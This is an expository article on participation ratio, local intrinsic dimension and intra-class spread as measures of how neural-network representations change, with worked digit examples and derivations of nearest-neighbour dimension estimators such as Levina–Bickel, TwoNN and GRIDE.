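# Participation ratio, local dimension and class spread as measures of change in neural representations

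## Clouds of activations and the ways they can change

The participation ratio, the local intrinsic dimension and the intra-class spread are three numbers that describe how a neural network arranges a set of inputs. A network consists of layers of simple computing units. When it receives an image or a sentence, each unit produces a number, called its activation, and the list of activations at one layer is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A layer of 2,048 units therefore represents each image as a point with 2,048 coordinates, and ten thousand images form a cloud of ten thousand points. The shape of the cloud depends on both the images and the network. Researchers use the three numbers to track how the cloud's shape changes while a network trains, or while a generative model (one that produces images or text) learns from its own output.

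Neuroscientists describe brain activity in the same way. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, treat the firing rates of N neurons as one point in a space with N axes. In machine learning, this space is usually called latent space. The network whose activations are measured is called the feature extractor, and its weights are usually frozen.

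Each image gives one point per layer. A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its own vector at every layer, so researchers have to decide how to represent the prompt as a single point. They often use the last token's vector because it carries information about everything that came before it (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*).

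### A cloud of eight points

Suppose a network sorts handwritten digits and one of its layers has only three units. Four images of a 1 and four of an 8 produce these activations:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, second | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, third | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, fourth | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 8, first | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 8, second | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 8, third | 6 | 6 | 4 |
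| 8, fourth | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The 1s are centred at (2, 2, 2) and the 8s at (6, 6, 2). The covariance matrix summarises the shape of the whole cloud. It has one row and one column per unit. Its diagonal entries are the units' variances, and each other entry is the covariance of two units, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Here the variances are 5.5, 5.5 and 1, and the only nonzero covariance is 2.5, between units 1 and 2.

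The axes of the individual units are seldom the most informative directions. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the data have zero covariance between any two of them. Each direction's eigenvalue is the variance along it, which *Hidden connectivity structures control collective network dynamics* (2023) calls the intensity of the variability. Principal component analysis describes data by these directions, largest eigenvalue first. The eight points have eigenvalues of 8, 3 and 1. The largest belongs to the direction in which units 1 and 2 rise together, which separates the 1s from the 8s and accounts for two thirds of the variance. The direction in which unit 1 rises while unit 2 falls accounts for a quarter, and the axis of unit 3, along which only the 8s vary, accounts for the remaining twelfth.

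Nearest neighbours give different information because they involve only a small part of the cloud at a time. The three nearest neighbours of the first 8, at (7, 5, 2), are also 8s, two at a distance of 2.4 and one at 2.8. Its fourth neighbour is a 1, at a distance of 5.7. A method that uses three neighbours therefore stays within the class here, while a fourth neighbour brings in a point from the other class. The number of neighbours, k, sets the neighbourhood scale.

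### The manifold hypothesis

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and the points rarely fill the available space. According to the manifold hypothesis, many high-dimensional datasets lie on or near a manifold (a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent) of far lower dimension. Many researchers think this structure partly explains the success of deep learning, but Schulte and Rügamer note that the hypothesis is still disputed. Researchers apply it to both raw data and representations. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an estimated dimension of about 15 to 22 for the hidden states of small language models (the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families), which have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. Such estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, so the gap between the true dimension and the number of coordinates may be smaller than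 these figures suggest.

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which fits poorly with the eight digits above, where the 1s lie along a line and the 8s spread over a plane. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, proposed that images lie on several separate manifolds, which may differ in dimension, and that class labels roughly mark the pieces. For example, one can imagine deforming any handwritten 2 into any other 2 while it remains a 2 throughout, but the images between a 2 and an 8 would be neither digit.

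Brown and colleagues tested this with generators that turn random noise into images. A continuous network that starts from one connected region of noise cannot produce disconnected pieces, so it also generates implausible images that lie between them. If classes are separate, a set of small generators, one per class, should therefore beat a single generator that uses the same amount of computation. They scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a distance between two sets of images computed from their representations, where lower is better. Splitting by class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on the digits of MNIST and from 51.2 to 36.8 on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. A random split made both scores worse, so the extra parameters of several generators do not explain the gain. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, however, the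 split by class raised the distance from 145.0 to 209.9, which they attribute to too few images per class. On the house numbers of SVHN, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. SVHN was also the only one of six datasets in which the estimated dimension hardly differed between classes. The results thus support separate manifolds for some image collections and leave the question open for others.

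### One curve, two dimensions

An object's local and global dimensions can differ. A thin wire wound into a spring has a local dimension of one, because from any point on the wire the only way to move is forwards or backwards along it. The spring as a whole occupies height, width and depth. If it has many turns and its points vary about as much in height as in width, its three covariance eigenvalues are nearly equal and its global dimension is about three. Pulling the wire straight reduces the global dimension to one without changing the local dimension.

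The global number can also be smaller than the local one. A long, narrow ribbon has two directions at every point, but nearly all its variance lies along its length, so a count of directions weighted by variance is close to one.

Jazayeri and Ostojic call the two quantities the embedding dimension and the intrinsic dimension. They describe recordings from the head-direction cells of mice in which the activity formed a ring. One angle, the direction of the animal's head, was enough to locate a point on the ring, but the ring twisted through many dimensions of the activity space.

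Language models contain curves of this kind too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to track how many characters are already on the current line. They averaged the activations after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150, and these averages formed a twisting curve. Position along the curve depends only on the count, but capturing 95% of the variance takes six principal components. In the first three, the curve resembles a helix. Although the curve is not straight, a linear readout of the same network recovers the count very well, explaining 98.5% of the variance after the first layer. A caveat from *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) applies to any curve drawn through averages: the averages can line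 up neatly while the individual tokens scatter widely around them.

The spring's local dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. At distances smaller than the wire's thickness, the spring is a solid with three directions of movement. At distances larger than the gap between turns, a point's neighbours include points on the next coil. Mathematicians also assign a single intrinsic dimension to a whole set. One standard definition, the Hausdorff dimension, gives a union of manifolds the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece. This still counts directions of movement, and for the spring, treated as a curve, it is one. "Global dimension" here always means the number of axes over which the cloud spreads.

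### Where the three measures come from

The participation ratio measures global dimension. It is a soft count of the covariance eigenvalues. D equal eigenvalues give exactly D, and a very small extra one hardly changes the result, though it raises the matrix's rank by one. The eight digits have a participation ratio of about 1.9. Physicists use the same expression to tell whether a wave in a disordered material spreads through it or stays in one place. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) mentions this use before applying the measure to simulated neurons. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) credits the measure to Bell and Dean in 1970 and its later use to Gao and colleagues. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) examines whether one can trust the simple, low-dimensional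 pictures that come from a few hundred neurons in a circuit of billions.

The local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary around one point, and researchers usually average it over all points. The term "intrinsic dimension" goes back to work on signals in the 1960s. The version most common in studies of neural networks comes from statistics, where Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel derived an estimator in 2004 based on the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours.

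The intra-class spread is the typical distance between the examples of a class and the centre of that class, averaged over the classes. It is used in the study of classification, where tight, widely separated groups are easy to distinguish. In the example, it is 2.2 for the 1s and 1.7 for the 8s. The spread has the same unit as the activations, so doubling every activation doubles it. The two dimensions stay the same because they have no unit.

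*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) uses participation ratio, local dimension and class spread together because they can change independently. For example, small wrinkles in a manifold raise its local dimension but barely change its participation ratio.

### What changed: the data, the network or both

A fall in any of these numbers has no meaning until one knows what the researcher held fixed.

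**The data change and the feature extractor stays fixed.** Any difference between two clouds must come from the inputs. If someone removes all the 8s from the example, the remaining points lie on one line and the participation ratio drops from 1.9 to 1 because the dataset is less varied. The difference can still have a cause other than the one the researcher had in mind. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026), nouns had a higher local dimension than prepositions in the language model Qwen3-8B. But nouns are also more varied, and once the researchers matched the two samples for word diversity and frequency, prepositions had the higher local dimension.

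When the data that a model meets differ from those it learned from, the change is a distribution shift. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution and inputs from another are out-of-distribution; Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y has moved, and the three measures respond differently to each:

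- In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. A vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night is a case from Hodge and colleagues. The points themselves move, so all three measures can change.
- In a label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not: the classes look as before but occur in other proportions. If nine in ten of the digits were 8s, the participation ratio would rise from 1.9 to 2.7. The intra-class spread would stay the same, because it weights every class equally.
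- In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. People now attach different labels to the same inputs. With a fixed extractor no point moves, so the participation ratio and the local dimension cannot register the change at all. The spread can, since it groups points by label.

**The network changes while the data stay fixed.** Researchers pass the same inputs through successive versions of a model. Suppose further training pushes the centres of the 1s and the 8s twice as far apart and changes nothing else. The largest eigenvalue then grows from 8 to 32 and the participation ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.3, although the images are the same and the classes have become easier to separate. A fall can also accompany improvement in real networks. In *Less is More* (2025), the mean local dimension of the training data dropped as accuracy on held-out data rose, in small models that exhibit "grokking",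 a late jump from memorising examples to generalising. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small model in which a curve like the character-counting one emerges at about the time the model begins to predict line breaks accurately.

The inputs and the network can both change. Vats and colleagues recount an experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses images into short codes and whose decoder turns codes back into images. Each generation of the model trained on images that the previous generation had produced. After a few rounds, the codes had shrunk towards their average and the digits had blurred into one another. Because the encoder had changed along with the images, the shrinkage of the codes alone is not a measure of how much variety the images had lost. The two effects can even cancel.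 Suppose the images of each class become so alike that their representations would spread half as far with the old encoder. If the new encoder doubles every activation, the measured spread stays the same.

One way to separate them is to keep the original images and encoder and measure all four combinations of old and new images and encoders. Vats and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring all images with fixed networks, a digit classifier for MNIST and the image classifier Inception-V3 for photographs. Some of their generators train from scratch in every generation, but the measurements are still of changing data in a fixed latent space.

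## The mathematics of participation ratio and intra-class spread

Let λ₁, …, λ_N be the eigenvalues of a cloud's covariance matrix Σ, where N is the number of units in the layer. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

If D eigenvalues equal a positive number c and the rest are zero, the numerator is (Dc)² and the denominator is Dc², so the ratio is D. If the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the ratio is less than the number of them. For eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the ratio is 8² / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22, or about 2.9.

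Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives its share of the variance, here 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If we pick two directions independently at random, with these shares as probabilities, we get the same direction twice with probability 22/64. The participation ratio is one over that probability. With D equal directions, the probability is 1/D, so the ratio is D.

Nobody needs to find the eigenvalues to compute it. Their sum is the trace of the covariance matrix, tr(Σ), which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The sum of their squares is tr(Σ²), which for a covariance matrix is the sum of all its squared entries. Therefore

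PR = tr(Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

For the eight digits, this gives 12² / (5.5² + 5.5² + 1² + 2 × 2.5²) = 144/74, or about 1.9. The covariances between units appear only in the denominator, so at fixed variances any correlation lowers the ratio. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) considers the case where all pairs of neurons are equally correlated. If N units have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the formula becomes N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²). A hundred units then have a participation ratio of about 50 when ρ is 0.1 and about 10 when it is 0.3. Adding units raises the ratio, but it always stays below 1/ρ², which is 100 in the first case and about 11 in the second.

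### Rank, effective rank and stable rank

Several other measures turn the same eigenvalues into a count. Matrix rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the variance shares p₁, …, p_N, or exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − … − p_N ln p_N). Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. The table compares these measures on the four eigenvalues above, then on the same four plus a hundred small ones that together account for a ninth of the variance.

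| Measure | 4, 2, 1, 1 | With a hundred more eigenvalues of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix rank | 4 | 104 |
| Effective rank | 3.36 | 6.95 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Stable rank | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The measures always come in this order, though they are all equal when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. *BenchScope* (2026), which uses the participation ratio to estimate how many independent things a set of AI benchmarks measures, partly explains the order by noting that the participation ratio is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order 2. Rényi entropies of higher order give more weight to the largest shares of variance. Matrix rank corresponds to order 0, effective rank to order 1 and stable rank to the limit of infinite order. A change confined to low-variance directions can therefore double the effective rank while barely changing the participation ratio.

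A researcher can also count the eigenvalues that reach a threshold. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) computes a numerical rank, which is the number of eigenvalues that are at least a thousandth of the largest. In the table's right-hand column, that threshold is 0.004, so all 104 directions count. If the faint directions had a variance of 0.003, none of them would count. Another common choice is the number of principal components that explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* uses the participation ratio to avoid picking such a share.

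The two approaches often agree roughly. Gao and colleagues calculated that, for several typical spectra, a number of components equal to the participation ratio explains 80 to 90% of the variance. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, in proportion to e^(−i/D), the participation ratio is about 2D, and that many components explain 86%. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work but gives the range as 70 to 80%. Neither range holds when one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. For example, with one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 1, the participation ratio is 3.3, but the three largest components explain only 63% of the variance.

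Published values are comparable only if they come from the same formula. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) uses singular values instead of eigenvalues. The singular values of a centred data matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so this choice would raise the result for eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 from 2.9 to 3.7. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) divides the ratio by the number of neurons, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

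### A dimension for neural activity

*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* used the participation ratio to measure the dimension of neural activity two years before Gao and colleagues, who added a justification and an upper bound. They justified it on the grounds that the ratio is a simple function of the covariance matrix's entries, which makes it possible to prove theorems about it. A count of dimensions based on explained variance is more complex because it depends on the individual eigenvalues, which are roots of a polynomial whose degree is the number of neurons.

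They also point out that one can swap neurons and experimental conditions when computing the ratio. After subtracting each neuron's mean, the matrix that compares neurons across conditions and the matrix that compares conditions across neurons have the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from a common factor. Someone with 500 images and 2,048 units can therefore work with a 500-by-500 matrix. The ratio also can't exceed the number of neurons or the number of conditions, whichever is smaller. One table of benchmark scores in *BenchScope* has 3 rows and 3,098 columns, so its participation ratio is at most 3 however varied the scores are. Chun and colleagues show that small samples bias the ratio even when it is well below this limit.

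The upper bound depends on the task. Gao and colleagues analysed recordings from two monkeys that reached for eight targets, and found participation ratios of 7.1 for 109 neurons and 4.6 for 42. In the first monkey, a reach took about 600 milliseconds, and the activity needed about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably. The activity also changed only gradually with the direction of the reach. Activity that changes this gradually can vary along only a limited number of dimensions during a short reach, and the researchers calculated maximum participation ratios of 10.5 and 8.6 for the two animals. The simple task and smooth activity were therefore enough to explain why the measured ratios were so far below the number of neurons.

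### Intra-class spread

The participation ratio ignores class labels and the size of the cloud. The intra-class spread uses both. With C classes whose centres are μ_c, Vats and colleagues define it through root-mean-square distances:

s_c = √(mean of ‖x − μ_c‖² over the points x in class c)

σ_intra = (s₁ + … + s_C) / C

The squared spread of a class is the trace of its covariance matrix. By Pythagoras, a point's squared distance from the class centre is the sum of its squared deviations in the individual units. Averaging over the class turns each squared deviation into the variance of one unit, and the trace is the sum of these variances. (Each variance here is an average over the number of points, not one less.) In the example, the 1s have squared distances of 2, 2, 8 and 8, with a mean of 5. Their unit variances are 2.5, 2.5 and 0, which also add up to 5, so their spread is √5, or about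 2.2. The 8s have a squared spread of 3, and σ_intra is about 2.

The formula takes the square root before averaging, so σ_intra does not determine the total variance within classes. If two classes have spreads of 1 and 7, σ_intra is 4, while the square root of their average variance is 5.

Within a class, the spread measures how much variation there is, and the participation ratio measures how evenly it is distributed across directions. A class with a variance of 4 in one direction and a class with a variance of 1 in each of four directions both have a spread of 2, but their participation ratios are 1 and 4. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports an experiment in which 15 language models wrote 50 metaphors each on twelve topics, and an embedding model turned every response into a vector. If each language model is treated as a class, the topic "time" had the smallest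 variance within classes of all twelve and the highest participation ratio. Four in five responses compared time to a river, and the remaining differences were small but pointed in many directions. Ranking the topics by participation ratio alone would therefore have made one of the most repetitive topics look the most varied.

### Variation within and between classes

The deviation of a point x from the overall mean μ has two parts, x − μ_c and μ_c − μ. The covariance matrix averages products of deviations. The cross-products of the two parts average to zero within every class, because deviations from a class's own centre cancel out. This leaves

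Σ = Σ_W + Σ_B

where Σ_W is the average of the classes' covariance matrices and Σ_B is the covariance matrix of their centres, both weighted by class size. Taking traces splits the total variance in the same way. In the digit example, the total of 12 consists of 4 within classes and 8 between them.

Participation ratios do not add up like this, because they depend on how the two matrices overlap. Take two classes of equal size with the same centre, each with a variance of 1 in the same ten directions. The participation ratio of the whole cloud is 10. Now move the classes until their centres are 6 apart along one of those directions. Each centre is 3 from the overall mean, which adds a between-class variance of 9. The eigenvalues are now one 10 and nine 1s, and the ratio is

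19² / (10² + 9 × 1²) = 361/109 ≈ 3.3

Within each class, the participation ratio is still 10 and the spread is still √10, or about 3.2. Moving the centres even further apart would bring the participation ratio of the whole cloud closer to 1.

The same amount of between-class variance can instead raise the participation ratio. With ten or more classes, the centres can differ in nine new directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The cloud then has 19 equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 19.

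To compare the two kinds of variation directly, researchers use a ratio called NC1. The name comes from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020: late in the training of a classifier, the representations of each class in the last hidden layer draw together until almost no variation is left within the class. Chou and colleagues compute

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / P

where P is the number of classes and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, which inverts the matrix only in directions in which the centres differ. In each of those directions, one divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance, then adds up the results and divides by P. A smaller value means a stronger collapse.

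For the two classes with centres 6 apart, NC1 is (1/9)/2, or 0.056. Doubling the distance between the centres reduces it to 0.014, although the spread stays at 3.2. A low NC1 can therefore come from distant centres as well as from compact classes. NC1 can even be zero for classes that have not collapsed at all. In the eight digits, the values of units 1 and 2 always add up to 4 for a 1 and to 12 for an 8, so neither class varies along the direction that separates them.

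NC1 also depends on a threshold. Chou and colleagues drop directions in which the between-class variance is less than a thousandth of its maximum. Suppose the centres of three classes have a variance of 9 in one direction and 0.0091 in another, and the within-class variance is 1 in both. NC1 is then about 37. If the smaller between-class variance fell to 0.0089, that direction would be dropped and NC1 would fall to about 0.04.

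### Per-class and pooled ratios

Vats and colleagues compute one participation ratio from all classes pooled, while Chou and colleagues compute one for each class and average them. When the two classes above moved apart, the pooled ratio fell from 10 to 3.3 and the per-class average stayed at 10. If a paper reports only "the participation ratio", readers can't tell whether the classes came to vary along fewer directions or only moved apart.

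The pooled ratio can also rise while every class shrinks to a point. Suppose the centres of ten classes have a variance of 1 in each of nine directions, and every class has a variance of 10 along the same one of those directions. The pooled covariance has one eigenvalue of 11 and eight of 1, so the pooled ratio is 2.8. If the variation within classes disappears, nine equal eigenvalues remain and the ratio rises to 9.

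In the metaphor experiment, the researchers measured the participation ratio at all three levels. Averaged over the twelve topics, it was 9.3 within a language model, 4.6 among the models' centres and 13.8 for the pooled responses. When the researchers gave the models the persona of a poet, the three values rose to 19.2, 5.8 and 44.8. The pooled ratio more than tripled, while the ratio within models about doubled and the one among centres rose by a quarter. Readers could not have told from the pooled value alone that most of the change happened within the models.

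### What leaves the measures unchanged

| Change to the cloud | Participation ratio | Intra-class spread | NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift all points by the same vector | same | same | same |
| Rotate or reflect the cloud | same | same | same |
| Multiply all activations by a > 0 | same | multiplied by a | same |
| Multiply one unit's activations by a | can change | can change | can change |
| Scale each vector to length 1 | can change | can change | can change |

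Shifting the whole cloud of points leaves the participation ratio unchanged only if one subtracts the mean first. Chun and colleagues distinguish this centred version from an uncentred one, which counts the cloud's distance from the origin as variation. For the eight digits, the uncentred ratio is 1.2 instead of 1.9, and it approaches 1 as the cloud moves further from the origin.

Because uniform scaling changes the spread, raw spreads are easiest to compare when they come from the same frozen feature extractor.

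Rescaling a single unit stretches the cloud along one axis and changes the balance of variances. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares survey answers from 12,442 people with answers that language models generated in their place. It avoids this scaling effect by standardising each of 15 answers to the same variance, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix. Standardising the units for the eight digits raises their participation ratio from 1.9 to 2.6, because unit 3, which had the smallest variance, now counts as much as the others. Standardising may or may not be an improvement, depending on whether the differences in variance between units carry meaning.

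Scaling each vector to length 1 is more drastic. Many studies of text embeddings do it because they compare vectors by the angle between them. It moves every point onto the unit sphere, so vectors that differ only in length become identical. The squared spread of a class becomes 1 − ‖μ_c‖², where μ_c is the mean of the class's scaled vectors. It is therefore at most 1 and depends only on how closely the vectors' directions agree. Multiplying all activations by a constant beforehand no longer has any effect. Shifting them still does, because a class far from the origin covers a smaller angle than an equally wide class close to it.

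In the digit example, the spread of the 1s falls from 2.2 to 0.53. The 8s lie farther from the origin, and their spread falls from 1.7 to 0.19. The two class centres lie in similar directions from the origin, so most of the separation between the classes also disappears, and the between-class share of the variance drops from two thirds to less than a fifth. The pooled participation ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.7.

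## The mathematics of local intrinsic dimension

The participation ratio and the intra-class spread depend only on means and covariances, whereas the local intrinsic dimension depends on how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a plane the number quadruples, and in ten dimensions it grows by a factor of 1,024. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r is proportional to r^d.

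The pointwise dimension makes this exact. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around a point x, and let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a random point from the distribution falls inside it. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r → 0

If the probability is C·r^d for some constant C, the ratio equals d + log C / log r. The second term goes to zero as r shrinks, because log r goes to minus infinity, but it does so slowly. For points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, the ratio at the centre is 1.50 at a radius of 0.1 and only 1.83 at a radius of 0.001. Comparing two radii removes C and gives a much better estimate. In the same square, the ball of radius 0.2 has four times the probability of the ball of radius 0.1, and log 4 / log 2 is exactly 2.

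The limit cannot be computed from a finite dataset, because once r is smaller than the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, the ball contains only x. Its share of the n points then stays at 1/n while log r goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to zero. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) makes the similar geometric point that a curve can pass through any finite set of points, so only the underlying distribution has an intrinsic dimension. Every estimate measures how the ball's share of the points grows with r at some finite distance, and assumes that it would grow the same way at smaller ones.

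### The Levina–Bickel estimator

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, choose the dimension d that makes the observed neighbour distances most probable. They assume a constant density of ρ points per unit of volume within a distance R of x. A d-dimensional ball of radius t around x has volume V·t^d, where V is the volume of the ball of radius 1, so it contains c·t^d neighbours on average, with c = ρV. They also treat the points as a Poisson process, in which the counts in separate regions are independent and follow Poisson distributions.

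As t increases, new neighbours then appear at the rate c·d·t^(d−1), the derivative of c·t^d. Suppose there are N neighbours within R, at distances r₁ to r_N. The log-likelihood of a Poisson process is the sum of the log rates at the observed points minus the expected total count:

L = N log c + N log d + (d − 1)(log r₁ + … + log r_N) − c·R^d

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c·R^d = N, so the expected count equals the observed one. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

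N/d + (log r₁ + … + log r_N) − c·R^d·log R = 0

Replacing c·R^d by N and rearranging gives

N/d = log(R/r₁) + … + log(R/r_N)

The density has dropped out, which is why the method works without knowing it. In practice it is easier to choose a number of neighbours k than a radius. R then becomes r_k, the k-th neighbour contributes log 1 = 0, and the remaining k − 1 neighbours give

d̂ = (k − 1) / [log(r_k/r₁) + … + log(r_k/r_(k−1))]

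Take a point whose four nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The logarithms of 2.0/1.0, 2.0/1.2 and 2.0/1.5 are 0.69, 0.51 and 0.29, which add up to 1.49. The estimated local dimension is 3/1.49, or about 2.0.

This formula overestimates d on average. If the assumptions hold, the logarithms behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so their sum averages (k − 1)/d. But the estimate divides by that sum, and the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average. This makes the estimate too high by an average factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is 1.5 for four neighbours and about 1.06 for twenty. Replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the numerator corrects this and lowers the estimate in the example to about 1.3. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of d/√(k − 3). With four neighbours this equals d, so both the original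 and corrected estimates are very weak evidence about a single point. With twenty it is about a quarter of d.

### Averaging over points

Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all points, and then over k from 10 to 20. In a comment on their paper, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani argued for averaging the inverses instead. Suppose every point has the same d, although the density may differ from point to point. If one treats the neighbourhoods as independent, their log-likelihoods add up. Writing S_i for the sum of logarithms at point i, the maximum is at

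d̂ = n(k − 1) / (S₁ + … + S_n)

Each point's own estimate is (k − 1)/S_i, so the combined estimate is the harmonic mean of the individual ones. Suppose a second point has neighbours at distances 1.6, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, which gives it an estimate of 7.9. The plain average of the two points' estimates is 5.0 and the harmonic mean is 3.2. The plain average gives a lot of weight to neighbourhoods where the distances are nearly equal. With the k − 1 formula and three neighbours, the plain average converges to twice the true dimension as the number of points n grows, whereas the bias of the harmonic mean vanishes.

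The argument assumes that there is a single d to estimate. If half the points have dimension 1 and half have dimension 4, the plain average is 2.5 and the harmonic mean is 1.6, even with perfect estimates at every point, and neither value is the dimension of any point. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) present both averages as options in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, a study of 28 models, so readers need to know which one a paper used before comparing its values with another paper's.

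The estimates at different points are also only approximately independent, because nearby points share neighbours. Levina and Bickel argue that n points form about n/k separate groups. The variance of the average still falls in proportion to 1/n, but error bars that treat the estimates as independent can be too narrow.

### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced the neighbourhood to two points. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses the ratio of the second neighbour distance to the first, μ = r₂/r₁. (This μ is an ordinary number and has nothing to do with the probability in the definition above.)

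In a Poisson process, a region of volume v is empty with probability e^(−ρv). Let v₁ be the volume of the ball that just reaches the first neighbour. It has probability density ρe^(−ρv₁). The ratio μ exceeds a number m when the shell between r₁ and m·r₁ is empty, and that shell has volume (m^d − 1)v₁. Averaging over v₁ gives

P(μ > m) = ∫₀^∞ ρe^(−ρv₁) · e^(−ρ(m^d − 1)v₁) dv₁ = m^(−d)

The density of the data points cancels again, leaving the cumulative distribution F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d) for μ above 1. Its derivative is the probability density d·μ^(−(d+1)), so μ follows a Pareto distribution.

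Taking logarithms turns this into the equation of a straight line, −log(1 − F(μ)) = d·log μ. Facco and colleagues sort the n ratios, use i/n as the value of F for the i-th smallest, and fit a line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate of d. They drop the largest tenth of the ratios because a few isolated points can tilt the line. In a heavy-tailed dataset with 20 dimensions, dropping them changed the estimate from about 6 to about 22.

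*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a shortcut for estimating d from the median ratio alone. At the median, F is one half, so d = log 2 / log μ. A median of 1.41 means two dimensions, and 1.07 means about ten. In a hundred dimensions the median is 1.007, so even tiny errors in the distances matter.

TwoNN is closely related to the Levina–Bickel estimator. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, proved that the ratios of successive neighbour distances at a point are independent and that r_l/r_(l−1) has a Pareto distribution with exponent (l − 1)d. Combining them by maximum likelihood weights the logarithm of each ratio by l − 1. For the distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, the weighted sum is

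1 × log(1.2/1.0) + 2 × log(1.5/1.2) + 3 × log(2.0/1.5) = 1.49

which is the sum from before. Over a whole dataset, the same calculation leads to MacKay and Ghahramani's harmonic mean, and with k = 2 it is a maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN. The first ratio alone would give this point a dimension of 1/log 1.2, or 5.5. One ratio is too noisy to use, which is why TwoNN combines the ratios of many points into one value for the dataset.

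### GRIDE

Using only two neighbours gives the smallest scale that the data allow, where measurement noise has the most influence. Discarding points widens the scale, because the remaining neighbours lie farther apart, but this wastes data. In *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) keep all the points and use a more distant pair of neighbours. Their method, GRIDE, takes the ratio of the distance to the n₂-th neighbour to the distance to the n₁-th, with n₁ < n₂.

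One can derive its distribution from volumes. Given the distance to the n₂-th neighbour, the n₂ − 1 closer ones lie evenly throughout the ball. The share of the ball's volume within the n₁-th neighbour's distance, which is μ^(−d), is therefore distributed like the n₁-th smallest of n₂ − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. Converting from volume to distance gives the density

f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / [μ^((n₂−1)d+1) · B(n₂ − n₁, n₁)]

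where B is the Beta function, which makes the total probability 1. Setting n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 recovers the density of TwoNN. There is usually no explicit formula for the best d, but the log-likelihood has a single peak that a computer finds easily.

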